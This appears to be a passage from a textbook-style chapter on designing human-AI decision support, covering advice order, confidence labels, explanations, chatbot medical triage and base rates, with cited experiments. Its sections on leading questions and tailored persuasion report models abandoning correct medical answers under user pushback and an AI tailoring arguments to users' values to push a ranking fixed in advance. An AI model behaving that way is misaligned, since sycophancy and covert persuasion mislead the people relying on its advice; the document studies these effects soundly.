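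A default can also stop being justified. The heart-sound program came with a 96% accuracy figure that was no longer true, and pre-selecting its answers would have kept steering doctors towards them. Anyone who makes a machine's answer the default is responsible for noticing when the machine gets worse.

### Choosing an order and a default

Which order is better depends on how much more often people switch to the machine's answer under one than under the other, and on how harmful the resulting mistakes are. Suppose that in a pilot with the dermatologist (0.70) and the machine (0.80), the judge-first order gives u = 0.34 and w = 0.20, as in the pooled data of Berger and colleagues, and the machine-first order gives u = 0.70 and w = 0.55. The second pair is invented. It describes someone who follows more of the advice without being any better at telling right advice from wrong.

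Out of 1,000 lesions, the machine-first order then corrects 86 more of her mistakes (0.24 × 0.36) and introduces 49 new ones (0.14 × 0.35). If all mistakes are equally serious, it is the better order because it gets 37 more lesions right. The judge-first order is better if an introduced mistake is more than about 1.8 times (86/49) as serious as a corrected one. For the expert at 0.90, the same rates correct 29 mistakes and introduce 63, so the judge-first order is better unless an introduced mistake is less than about half as serious as a corrected one. Even with the judge-first order she would score 0.891, slightly below her 0.90 alone, so a clinic might do better to show her no recommendation.

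Introduced mistakes may be worse because the person was right and can prove it, or because the machine repeats the same mistake across thousands of patients. More often, one wrong outcome is worse than the other. A designer who worries more about missed cancers than needless biopsies wants the dermatologist to follow "malignant" advice readily and "benign" advice reluctantly, and no single order of steps will do that. The procedure below therefore sets the order first and then treats the two kinds of advice differently.

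1. *Name the worse outcome and say how much worse it is.* On the crisis line, the four-to-one weighting puts the correct cut-off at a risk of 20%.
2. *Measure people and machine separately on the organisation's own cases.* Calculate the break-even ratio, once for cases where the worse outcome is possible and once for the rest. A machine-first pilot also needs a comparison group without advice.
3. *Pick the order from the ratio.* If the ratios point in opposite directions, use a checker that raises an alert only when the person's answer risks the worse outcome. If neither order beats the machine alone or the person alone, change the machine's role.
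4. *Let inaction lead to the cheaper mistake.* A lesion that nobody has signed off should go to a colleague, never to the archive. On a crisis line, where doing nothing is itself dangerous, the screen should preselect neither service and require a choice.
5. *Add effort only to correct a measured fault.* Suppose records show that operators behave as if the worse mistake were only three times as bad, so they call the police above 25% instead of 20%. Asking for a one-line reason before they send paramedics to a flagged call, at a felt cost of 0.25 on the same scale, would move the cut-off to about 19%. If operators already use the right cut-off, the same form would push them past it, to 15%.
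6. *Offer "cannot tell" at the same price as the other answers*, and count how often people choose it. If the rate collapses when the machine arrives, look at the cases where people used to decline and check whether the answers they now give are right.
7. *Write down the machine accuracy at which the choice of order would change.* With the uptake rates above and a dermatologist at 0.70, the machine-first order stops paying once the machine falls below about 69%. The clinic should switch to the judge-first order, or switch the program off, before it gets there.

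## Showing confidence and reasons

A machine can show its confidence in an answer and the reasons for it. Either may help a person recognise bad advice or may just make her agree more often, and it is hard to predict which.

### What a probability lets a person do

Suppose the program gives a lesion a 70% chance of being malignant, and the figure is calibrated. The patient then mentions that the mark has looked the same for ten years, which the program could not have learned from a photograph. Assume that patients report this for 20% of malignant lesions and 60% of benign ones. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines the two by multiplying odds:

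odds of malignancy = (0.70 / 0.30) × (0.20 / 0.60) = 0.78

Odds of 0.78 to 1 are a probability of about 44%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the dermatologist thinks a missed cancer and a needless biopsy equally bad, though in reality she wouldn't. She should then biopsy above 50% and leave this lesion alone. If the program had displayed 90%, the same patient report would have lowered her estimate only to 75%, and she should biopsy. The word "malignant" alone could mean either probability, so she could not tell from it whether the patient's report is a good enough reason to overrule the program.

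The multiplication is correct only if the program has not already used her evidence. Suppose she is reassured by the lesion's smooth border, which is visible in the photograph and is also three times as common among benign lesions as among malignant ones. If the program has already taken the border into account, the chance of malignancy is still 70%, and by lowering it to 44% she counts the border twice.

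### How people depart from Bayes' rule

Economists often use a formula from David Grether to describe the mistakes people make when combining evidence. The formula raises each set of odds to a power, and a power below 1 means the person gives that evidence too little weight. With a power of 0.5 on the machine's odds, the dermatologist who hears the patient's report would end up at 34% instead of 44%.

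Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) fitted this formula to radiologists' beliefs about abnormalities in X-rays. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), in the version that fitted best, ahead of 11 other models, the radiologists gave the machine's prediction too little weight and treated its evidence as separate from their own even though the two overlapped. On some cases they did better without seeing the prediction.

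The fact-checkers in the later experiment by Agarwal and colleagues also adjusted too little towards the machine's recommendations, but mainly because they were overconfident in their own evidence. The two faults probably need different remedies. Radiologists who underrate a program might respond to seeing its track record, while people who overrate themselves may need feedback on their own mistakes.

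Many systems show only a label, with no confidence figure. Kovach and colleagues studied how people respond to such labels when they don't know how the machine produced them. They showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces each. For each face, participants estimated the chance that the person was over 21, saw "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their estimate. About half had learned how accurate the program was.

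For that half, Bayes' rule predicts that if a program is right 80% of the time for both age groups, someone who puts the chance that a person is over 21 at 5% should go to about 17% after an "Over 21" label, a rise of 12 points. Someone at 50% should go to 80%, a rise of 30 points. Participants instead moved furthest when they had been nearly certain of the opposite answer and less when they had been undecided. Those who already put the chance above about 62% hardly moved at all after "Over 21". The pattern was the same whether or not they knew the program's accuracy, although individuals varied, and fewer than half showed a clear point beyond which agreement stopped moving them.

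A simple rule fits the average behaviour better than Grether's formula. Under this rule, people treat the label as a claim that the chance is above 50%, find the nearest belief consistent with that claim, and move part of the way there. Someone at 5% is about 45 points from that belief, someone at 40% is about ten points from it, and someone at 65% already agrees and doesn't move. A label therefore does little for a doctor who leans the same way as the machine, although agreement between two independent judges should make her more confident. This could matter before major surgery, when she needs to be nearly certain. A probability might have had more effect on people who already agreed with the label, but the experiment did not include one.

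### Hiding detail on purpose

If people use a probability badly, a less detailed display might lead to better decisions. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) propose replacing the probability with a label that shows only whether it is above or below a carefully chosen cut-off.

Showing less information can help. For example, the program might give 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% to four lesions with the same smooth border. These figures already account for the border, so the dermatologist should biopsy all four. But she counts the border again, arrives at 33%, 44%, 57% and 75%, and biopsies only the last two. On average, she will be right about 2.4 of the four. If the program instead displays "above 50%" for each lesion, she cannot tell them apart. Dreyfuss and Hoong assume that her belief will then be some average of the beliefs she would have held with the figures, which is 52% if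 she weights the four equally. She then biopsies all four and is right about 3.0 of them on average.

The label works by grouping the cases where she would wrongly overrule the machine with cases where she would follow it. If the reassuring evidence had been the patient's report, which the program did not have, her four estimates would have been correct, and she would have been right on about 2.6 of the four lesions with the figures but only 2.1 with the label.

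Dreyfuss and Hoong set out the conditions in a mathematical model. People who combine evidence correctly do best with the full figure. For people who don't, a designer who knew exactly what each person had seen could always find a label that did better. No designer knows this in practice, and the model then supports a weaker claim. The best cut-off for a label is close to the point at which one should act on the machine's figure alone, provided that

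- moving the cut-off slightly would hardly change who follows the label, and
- the people who follow it have seen much the same evidence as everyone else.

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested whether even the best label beats the full figure. They ran their experiment in October and November 2024 with 149 American loan specialists, who had an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist judged 50 real past applications, ten under each of five displays, and earned 10 cents for every loan they correctly approved or denied. The program had access to everything the specialists saw. Loans have an advantage over X-rays here because a lender eventually learns whether the borrower repaid, while radiology experiments usually have to treat the average opinion of leading experts as the truth.

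| Display | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No machine | 68% |
| Probability of repayment | 70% |
| Above or below 30% | 69% |
| Above or below 50% | 74% |
| Above or below 70% | 67% |

The label at 50% did best, as the model predicted for a task where both kinds of mistake are equally bad. It beat showing the probability by 4.0 points, or by 2.9 after the researchers adjusted for which applications each specialist saw. It also saved about three seconds per application. The labels at 30% and 70% did no better than working without the machine, so the gain came from choosing the right cut-off rather than from simplicity itself. On the crisis line, where endangering paramedics is four times as bad as sending the police needlessly, the corresponding label would be "above or below 20%".

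Users might not choose this cut-off for themselves. When Dreyfuss and Hoong asked the specialists where they would like it, many put it above 50%. Given a choice of display, 69 specialists preferred the probability, 45 preferred a label and 35 preferred no machine at all.

The program alone would have been right on 82% of the applications, far more than the specialists got right with any display. The label closed only about a third of the gap between the program's accuracy and that of specialists who saw the probability. Dreyfuss and Hoong keep people in the decision because of legal liability and rules such as those against discrimination in lending. A lender free of those constraints would do better to let the program decide.

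### When to show the full figure

Agarwal and colleagues found that showing the full probability worked best for the statements their policy left to people. The two papers disagree partly because their participants knew different things. The loan specialists' own reading of an application added nothing once the machine's score was known. The fact-checkers could search the web, which the model could not, so their evidence was mostly new to it. Their unaided judgments were only weakly correlated with the model's figures (0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones).

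The mathematical assumptions also differ. Agarwal and colleagues assume that a person's accuracy depends only on the average probability that a display conveys. This fails when the person and the machine share most of their evidence. Imagine a person who has exactly the same evidence as the machine. When the machine puts a case at 50%, she also puts it at 50%, and she is right half the time. A vaguer display that covers a mixture of cases, half at 0% and half at 100%, also averages 50%, but she knows the answer to every case. Dreyfuss and Hoong instead assume that a higher figure never makes a person less inclined to act, which allows for shared evidence.

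The experiments' results conflict less than their conclusions do. The fact-checking experiment had no two-way label, but it did test a three-level display, and people were about as accurate with it as with the full figure, with no statistically distinguishable difference. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that a two-way label would be the best display for the fact-checkers as well if the aim were to make them follow the model instead of making them right. Labels seem to raise agreement with the model in both settings, but whether that improves accuracy depends on what the person would otherwise have contributed.

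A clinic that uses the judge-first order can find out which setting it resembles. Among lesions the program scored at about 70%, the clinic can compare those the dermatologist first called malignant with those she first called benign. If both groups contain the same share of cancers, her judgment adds nothing to the program's figure, and the clinic should consider a label or automation. If the first group contains a much larger share, her judgment adds information, and she needs the full figure to weigh against it.

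A designer may also show nothing for some cases. Agarwal and colleagues note that hiding middling probabilities can be best where people stop looking for evidence once they see any probability. Their participants put in less effort when the model was confident, but the drop was too small to make hiding any probabilities worthwhile. Where people mainly fail to respond to extreme probabilities, it can be better to group those as "probably yes" and "probably no" and show the middling ones in full.

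### Reasons a person can check

An explanation should help a person catch the machine's errors if checking it takes less time than doing the task without help. Suppose a program recommends refusing a loan because the income on the form does not match the payslip on page 3. The loan specialist can turn to page 3, and if the figures do match, she has caught a mistake in a few seconds. But if a program labels a lesion malignant because of its "irregular pigment pattern", the dermatologist has to judge the pigment herself to check the explanation, which is much of the work of diagnosis. If she is busy, she will probably skip the check and learn only that the program gave a reason.

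The experiments below support this argument about effort only indirectly, because none of them varied how hard the explanation was to check.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, gave 320 people a short table of facts about a person and a prediction from GPT-4o, obtained in March 2025. Some participants judged whether a student would pass a course, and others whether an adult earned more than a certain income. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the model more, whether it was right or wrong, and accuracy did not change significantly. In exploratory analyses, the more persuasive texts also seemed to slow people down and make them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

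Readers could check little in these explanations. Someone told that a student will pass because she studies a lot can confirm that she studies a lot, but that fact was already in the table, and the doubtful part is whether it leads to a pass. Marusich and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people made better decisions when they saw information about a program's uncertainty along with its prediction than when they saw the prediction alone. Adding an explanation of the prediction did not improve their decisions.

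Explanations can also draw attention away from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people deciding whether to accept changes to a hospital's shift plan said they valued the explanations. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. The explanations did not significantly change how much advice they accepted or how confident they felt. The researchers concluded that people had read the explanation instead of verifying the advice. A better design might put the reason on the plan, for example by marking the two shifts that clash, so that people could check the explanation as they read it.

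### Reasons that only raise agreement

Showing people one extra number can make them more confident without helping them spot mistakes. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, asked people in Germany whether two photographs showed the same face. A face-recognition program that was right on about 93% of pairs labelled each pair "match" or "mismatch". In one of three experiments, 94 students believed they were using several programs, described as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy, although all the labels came from the same program. They did about equally well with each supposed program, and when the label was wrong, they did worse than with no program.

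In another of the experiments, 75 people saw the label alone on half of the pairs and the label with a similarity score on the rest. The score raised their performance by about 1%, and the whole gain came from pairs that the program had labelled correctly. On pairs it had labelled wrongly, people did slightly worse with the score, though not significantly so, and were more likely to choose "definitely" over "likely". There were only 12 such pairs, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

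Most of the wrong labels came with scores close to 60%, where the program switches from "mismatch" to "match", so such a score was a sign that the label might be wrong. But "62% similar" does not look doubtful to someone who doesn't know about the cut-off. A calibrated probability would have made the doubt visible by showing how often pairs with that score turn out to be the same person.

A language model can supply a fluent argument for any answer. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied how such arguments affect people's decisions in a field experiment with real entries to a social-innovation competition run by MIT Solve, which they first described in a 2024 working paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage*. The main figures come from *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account of the research that the technology company Okoone published in August 2026. In the experiment, 228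 experienced evaluators screened nearly 50 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw only a language model's verdict of pass or reject, and some saw both the verdict and the model's reasons. The researchers judged the evaluators' decisions against those of four experts.

Evaluators who saw the model's verdicts agreed with it about 75% of the time, with or without reasons, compared with 54% for those who worked alone. The reasons mattered most when the model recommended rejection. Evaluators who read them passed fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected, but also rejected substantially more that the experts wanted to keep. In signal detection terms, the reasons seem to have raised the threshold for passing a proposal without making evaluators better at telling good proposals from bad. Okoone reports that the researchers connect this with negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news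 more weight than good. Rejecting a proposal also commits the evaluator to nothing, and a ready-made argument makes the rejection easy to justify.

Published accounts differ on how much harm the reasons did. The abstract of *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* reports that people given the model's recommendations, with or without reasons, did better than people alone, and that the reasons increased compliance but not the quality of decisions. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* quotes the researchers as finding that recommendations improved decisions when given alone but not when given with written reasons. The reasons therefore either added no benefit or cancelled the benefit of the recommendation. The result comes from early screening, where evaluators know little about each proposal and could hardly have checked the model's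 claims about its prospects. In fraud checks, where missing a bad case is worse than investigating a good one, an organisation might welcome the same shift towards rejection.

When reasons are shown only on request, the people who need them may not see them. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acting as lending officers could find out why a program rated one borrower as riskier than another. The explanation might have revealed that race or gender had influenced the rating. Participants often chose not to look, especially when their bonuses depended on repayment. A lender should therefore have someone other than the decision-maker read the explanations, and should keep them for that purpose even if they don't improve accuracy.

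### Choosing a display

The choice depends first on whether the person has evidence the machine lacks, and then on what she can check in the time available.

| Display | Fits when | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Full probability | The person has evidence of her own, and the figures are calibrated | She acts in the same way at 60% as at 90% |
| Three levels | As above, but a precise figure takes too long to weigh | People treat the middle level as a yes or a no |
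| Two-way label | The machine already has the person's evidence, but a person must decide | People overrule correct labels as often as they overruled correct figures |
| Nothing on some cases | People stop looking for evidence once they see a middling figure | Accuracy on the blank cases is lower than it was with figures |
| Reasons | The person can check them faster than she can do the task | Agreement rises as much for wrong advice as for right advice |

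A team can start with the plainest display that fits and add reasons only if a trial shows that they raise u, the uptake of right advice, by clearly more than w, the uptake of wrong advice. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether reasons help. Suppose that written reasons raise both rates for the dermatologist by 16 points, from 0.34 to 0.50 and from 0.20 to 0.36. With the machine's accuracy at 0.80, hers rises from 0.754 to 0.770, but only because she defers more often to a machine that is more accurate than she is. She has become no better at telling good advice from bad (her d′ for advice falls slightly, from 0.43 to 0.36). If the machine's accuracy later drops to 0.60, the same reasons lower hers from 0.705 to 0.689, below the 0.70 she would reach alone.

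## Advice given by a chatbot in conversation

A designer wrote the question that the dermatologist and the crisis-line operator see, but a person who asks a chatbot for advice writes the question and so determines, usually unintentionally, which facts the answer will rest on. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how chatbots advise patients, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year.

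### What the user leaves out

Suppose a man with diabetes has been vomiting since the morning. He has skipped an insulin injection, his stomach hurts and his breathing feels odd. Together these facts suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication that needs emergency treatment. But he suspects last night's dinner, so he types "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" into a chatbot, leaving out his diabetes and the missed injection.

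*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports how ChatGPT replied in July 2026 to a message from a patient who did not mention his diabetes. The reply listed food poisoning, a stomach virus and some other causes, then recommended sips of fluid and bland food such as toast and bananas. It went on to list warning signs and ended with four questions, one of them about major medical conditions. If the patient reads that far and mentions his diabetes, the advice should change. If he stops at the food advice, he may go to bed without mentioning it.

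In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how often people make good decisions after talking to a chatbot. Between August and October 2024, the Oxford-led team gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors. Each participant played the patient, chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that led them to that choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models.

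| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Models in conversation with a user | 66% to 73% | not reported |
| People using a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | at most about 48% | no significant difference from chatbot users |

The control group's 48% was calculated from its published odds of naming a relevant condition, which were 1.76 times those of chatbot users. People with a chatbot were worse at this than people without one, and no better at choosing where to go. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

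The table shows two losses. The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations. Roughly 26 points were lost because users left things out or the models misread them. At least 34 more points were lost when a relevant condition appeared on the screen but the user left it out of the final answer. The second loss is larger, and better medical knowledge in the model would do little to reduce it.

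Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user added more later. Some people asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed what the chatbot would discuss. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

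Users were also poor at choosing among the chatbot's suggestions. Chatbots named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than choosing at random from the chatbot's list. Two users seem to have judged the suggestions by the chatbot's manner, and one remarked that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

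The participants were paid £2.25 to act as patients. A real patient has more reason to read carefully, but is also ill and perhaps frightened, and may not know which facts matter. The participants had all the facts in front of them and still left many out.

### What newer models change

The three models are now two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether people using them will do better too.

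Most tests of newer models have no human participants. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, it recommended a check within 24 to 48 hours instead of a visit to an emergency department. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that the 52% figure comes from four written cases, each in 16 versions. The test also required the chatbot to answer with one of four letters and did not allow it to ask questions.

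Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same cases to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the four emergencies, the models chose too low a level in 17% of responses in the original format. When they answered in ordinary prose, the figure was 50%, but each of those answers told the patient to see someone the same day. Whether those answers count as dangerous failures depends on how one converts prose to a four-point scale. The newer models look safer than you would expect from the 52% figure, but the man with diabetes might still take "today" to mean he can wait a few hours.

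Researchers cannot easily substitute simulated patients for real participants. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models playing the same roles, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did. The simulated patients' scores on a scenario also did not predict how well people had done on it.

### Leading questions

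The man's message contained a guess as well as his symptoms. Models tend to favour answers that match what the user appears to believe, which researchers call *sycophancy* when it makes the answers less accurate.

A mild hint in a question changes a chatbot's answers a little. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked either whether a treatment worked or whether it did *not* work. The evidence was the same, so the conclusion should have been too. Answers reached the same conclusion in 76.2% of pairs when both questions were positive, and in 72.0% when one was positive and the other negative. The drop of 4.2 points is real but smaller than the 23.8% of pairs that disagreed when both questions were positive.

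Hints have a larger effect when they accumulate. In four-message conversations, after the first message, the user mentioned a friend's experience, then asked the model to confirm that the treatment was safe, and finally thanked it for a recommendation it may not have made. Agreement in these conversations was 78.4% for repeated positive ones and 70.7% for opposite ones.

In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models with published weights would endorse false medical claims, using 1.2 million trials and one false claim per question. The models endorsed the claim in 2.53% of cases when it was in the user's first message, and switched to it in 6.99% of cases when the user raised it as an objection to a correct answer. An earlier study of similar questions found more sycophancy when the claim came in the first message, so the order may matter less than the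 choice of models and questions. The rates after an objection ranged from 0.41% for one model to 14.12% for another, and varied even more between questions.

A user who claimed to be a physician had 2.62 times a layperson's odds of talking the model out of a correct answer. This is a problem for clinics, because the users who state a profession are often the ones with authority to act. Fake sources made the model switch answers more often when they came in the first message and less often when they came with an objection. Putting the correct answer in the model's instructions reduced the switching but did not stop it. The way a user states an opinion may also matter. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites work in which "I think the answer is X" swayed models more than reporting someone else's view.

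None of these experiments measured what people then decided, but the formula from the first section gives a rough estimate of the effect. Out of 1,000 lesions, the machine was right and the dermatologist wrong on 240. If she disputed all 240 answers and the machine abandoned 7% of them, it would withdraw about 17 correct answers before she could accept them. She usually accepts 34% of such corrections, so she would lose about six right answers. With the model that changed its answers most often and a user who claimed to be a physician, the rate was 20.8%, and she would lose about 17.

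The harm to confidence may be larger. Suppose the man thinks there is a 70% chance that he has food poisoning. Suppose also that a chatbot told only his symptoms would suggest food poisoning to 80% of people who have it and 20% of people who don't. Its agreement should raise his estimate to about 90%, because the odds become (0.70 / 0.30) × (0.80 / 0.20), or 9.3 to 1. But if his hint makes the chatbot agree with 90% of people who have it and 60% of those who don't, the odds are only 3.5 to 1, or 78%. If he ignores the effect of his hint, he will think the chance of something else is 10% when, on these invented figures, it is 22%.

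A developer could have the program restate the question neutrally before answering it, though this would need testing. A user can do the same by giving the symptoms and leaving out their guess at the cause.

### From the answer to the decision

Medical scenarios have right answers, but people often ask chatbots for advice on questions that don't. Two experiments on money show how much such advice influences people.

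In spring 2024, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026, *Do People Follow AI Advice?*) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio and could revise their own allocation. Different versions of GPT-4 had generated the two portfolios from the same product information. The participants knew that an AI had made the recommendation, but not which model.

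To measure *pass-through*, the share of a difference in advice that ends up in people's decisions, the researchers placed every portfolio on a line on which the conservative recommendation is 0 and the aggressive one is 1:

pass-through = average final position after aggressive advice − average final position after conservative advice

On a scale from 0 (everybody ignored the advice) to 1 (everybody copied it), participants' use of the advice was about 0.37. Eighty-one percent of participants revised their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, by about half the suggested distance on average. Including a short rationale made no detectable difference.

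If the aggressive advice put 60% of the money in risky products and the conservative advice put in 20%, two groups of similar employees would end up with risky shares about 15 percentage points apart (0.37 × 40) because of a choice of model that they never saw. Expected returns also differed between the groups, but the advice did not detectably change return per unit of risk. People whose first portfolio was less efficient than the recommendation revised more, but did not end up significantly closer to it. The advice therefore mostly changed how much risk people took, which is a matter of taste, and did not reliably correct poor choices.

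Following advice only in part gives people some protection when the advice is bad, but a chatbot can weaken that protection by tailoring its arguments. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The researchers chose stocks that were about equally good investments and assigned the AI's ranking in advance, whatever the participant thought. For half the participants, the AI adapted the framing and emphasis of its arguments to their demographic details and values, without changing the recommendation or the evidence.

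With tailored arguments, 59.2% of people reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% without them. The odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking were 2.04 times as high with tailored arguments (95% interval 1.23 to 3.38). Matching the AI's conversational style to the user's personality, which the researchers varied separately, did not reliably change rankings.

The tailoring had no detectable effect on seven ratings of the AI, including response quality, correctness, trust and willingness to return, though an experiment of this size could have missed small effects. People did report feeling more influenced. Participants whose first ranking was far from the AI's moved more towards the AI's ranking, but judged its advice less correct. A company that surveys its users about satisfaction would therefore probably miss the effect, and a company that earns money from one of the options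 would have a reason not to look for it.

Chatbots sometimes need personal information to give good advice. The man with diabetes needs the chatbot to know more about him, because his diabetes should change what it recommends. The stock-pickers' details, by contrast, changed only how persuasively the AI argued for a ranking chosen without regard to them. A developer can check for this second use by running the same request with and without the user's profile. If the advice is identical and only the arguments change, the profile is there just to persuade.

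### Ask, answer, qualify or decline

A chatbot can respond to a vague request in several ways, and developers often mix them in one long reply.

| Response | Fits when | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before answering | One or two missing facts would change the action | People leave without answering, or their answers never change the advice |
| Give one answer | One action is sensible under every likely explanation | People with unusual circumstances get the standard advice |
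| Give several answers | The choice depends on taste, and the user can judge the options | People pick the wrong options about as often as the right ones |
| State what would change the answer | The user can check the condition alone | People who meet the condition do not act on it |
| Decline to choose | The evidence cannot separate the options, or someone better placed can decide | People ask elsewhere, or do nothing when they should act |

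Doctors ask questions before they give advice, and Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study that supports the practice. In that study, the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's own account agreed with the final one for 66 of 80 patients. Hua and colleagues also tested whether a short instruction would make chatbots ask questions first. They wrote four cases that open with a harmless-sounding message and ran each once on three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with and without the instruction.

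Without the instruction, the chatbot gave home-care advice in its first reply, before the patient had answered any questions, in 9 of 12 runs. With the instruction, it never did this, and in 10 of 12 runs it also wrote a summary that the patient could read to a clinician. No run without the instruction produced such a summary. But the researchers scored roughly the behaviour that the instruction described, so the result mainly shows that models can follow it. Even with the instruction, a chatbot can ask several sensible questions and miss an important one. In the vomiting case, only one of the three models asked in its first reply about medication or long-term illnesses such as diabetes.

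People seem willing to answer a chatbot's questions if the questions are easy to see. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four Google studies in which people brought their own health questions. In the first study, eight of ten participants preferred a chatbot that asked questions for at least four turns over one that answered immediately. In the second, the chatbot's questions appeared at varying places in long answers, and only one person in ten answered them directly. One participant thought they were rhetorical.

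In the largest study, 130 people tried an ordinary chatbot and one that put its questions in the main column and its current best answer beside them. Participants found the second more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference on ease of use or which they would choose next time. Sayres and colleagues did not measure whether anyone made a better decision, and they changed the layout and the questioning together. They also cite work in which prompting models to ask clarifying questions made the models perform worse.

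The argument against having a chatbot ask questions before giving advice is that people want an answer. In the second study, some of the people who preferred the ordinary chatbot liked its comprehensive replies. A man who is vomiting may not be willing to answer a series of questions, and he could stop at any of them without having received advice.

Whether a chatbot should give one answer or several depends on whether the user can recognise the right one. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) models a shopper who spends effort on describing what she wants and on looking through a list. If the assistant draws its suggestions from its estimate of what she might want, it is often best for her to give a partial description and then choose from several products, since the list covers what she left unsaid. In one example,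 the ideal list has 15 items.

But the model assumes that she always spots the best product on the list. That is roughly true of headphones but far from true of diagnoses, as Bean and colleagues' participants showed. Several options therefore suit a pension saver, who could compare aggressive and conservative portfolios and ask herself how much risk she can stand. A sick person is usually better off with one action that covers several possible causes. If missing ketoacidosis is 50 times as bad as a needless trip to hospital, the cut-off formula from the crisis line implies that he should go whenever the chance of ketoacidosis is above about 2% (1/51), without having to work out which illness he has.

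A chatbot that states what would change its answer avoids some of the delay of asking, because the user learns which fact matters even if he never replies. Chatbots already do this often. In the four emergencies that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested, 60% of the prose answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient should check or report. But the patient has to find the condition in the answer and see that it applies to him. In the reply that Hua and colleagues received, "significant underlying medical conditions" was in the last item of a list of warning signs, and a man who thinks of his diabetes as routine might not realize that the phrase includes it.

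Declining to choose respects the user most when the options are a matter of taste, and it would have let the stock-pickers form their own rankings. It also leaves room for people to say "I don't know", which they largely stop doing when a machine is available. But a user who wanted a direct answer may ask again in a more leading way until he gets one. In an emergency, if the chatbot declines to choose, the patient stays at home by default.

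One short reply can give the man with diabetes a direct answer and ask for the facts the chatbot needs. It could ask whether he has diabetes or takes regular medicine, and tell him that if he has diabetes and cannot stop vomiting, he should get emergency help now and not try to sleep it off. The advice about toast can wait for the next message, so he has less to remember and only one thing to do. *CARE-Bench* similarly argues for a few targeted questions with brief safety precautions instead of a long reply that mixes home care, warnings and questions.

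## How the place of use changes decisions

A hospital that buys the lesion classifier after a successful trial elsewhere gets the same program, wording and order of steps. But its patients, workload and staff are different, and each difference can change what people do with the output.

### How common the condition is

The two groups of dermatologists were each right on 75% of a set in which half the lesions were malignant. If both groups worked in a screening programme, they might see only 100 malignant lesions in 10,000.

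| Group | Cancers found | False alarms | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% hits, 20% false alarms | 70 | 1,980 | 79.9% |
| 80% hits, 30% false alarms | 80 | 2,970 | 70.1% |

The dermatologists' sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c) are the same as before, but benign lesions now outnumber malignant ones by 99 to 1, so overall accuracy depends almost entirely on the rate of false alarms. A dermatologist who called every lesion benign would be right 99% of the time but would miss every cancer.

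The second group finds ten more cancers and orders 990 more needless biopsies, so it does better only if missing a cancer is more than 99 times as bad as a needless biopsy. In a specialist clinic where 80% of the referred lesions are malignant, the second group would be right 78% of the time and the first 72%. There the second group is better unless a missed cancer is less than a quarter as bad as a needless biopsy. When two groups differ by the same number of points on hits and on false alarms, the break-even ratio is

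(1 − π) / π

where π is the share of cases that are truly positive.

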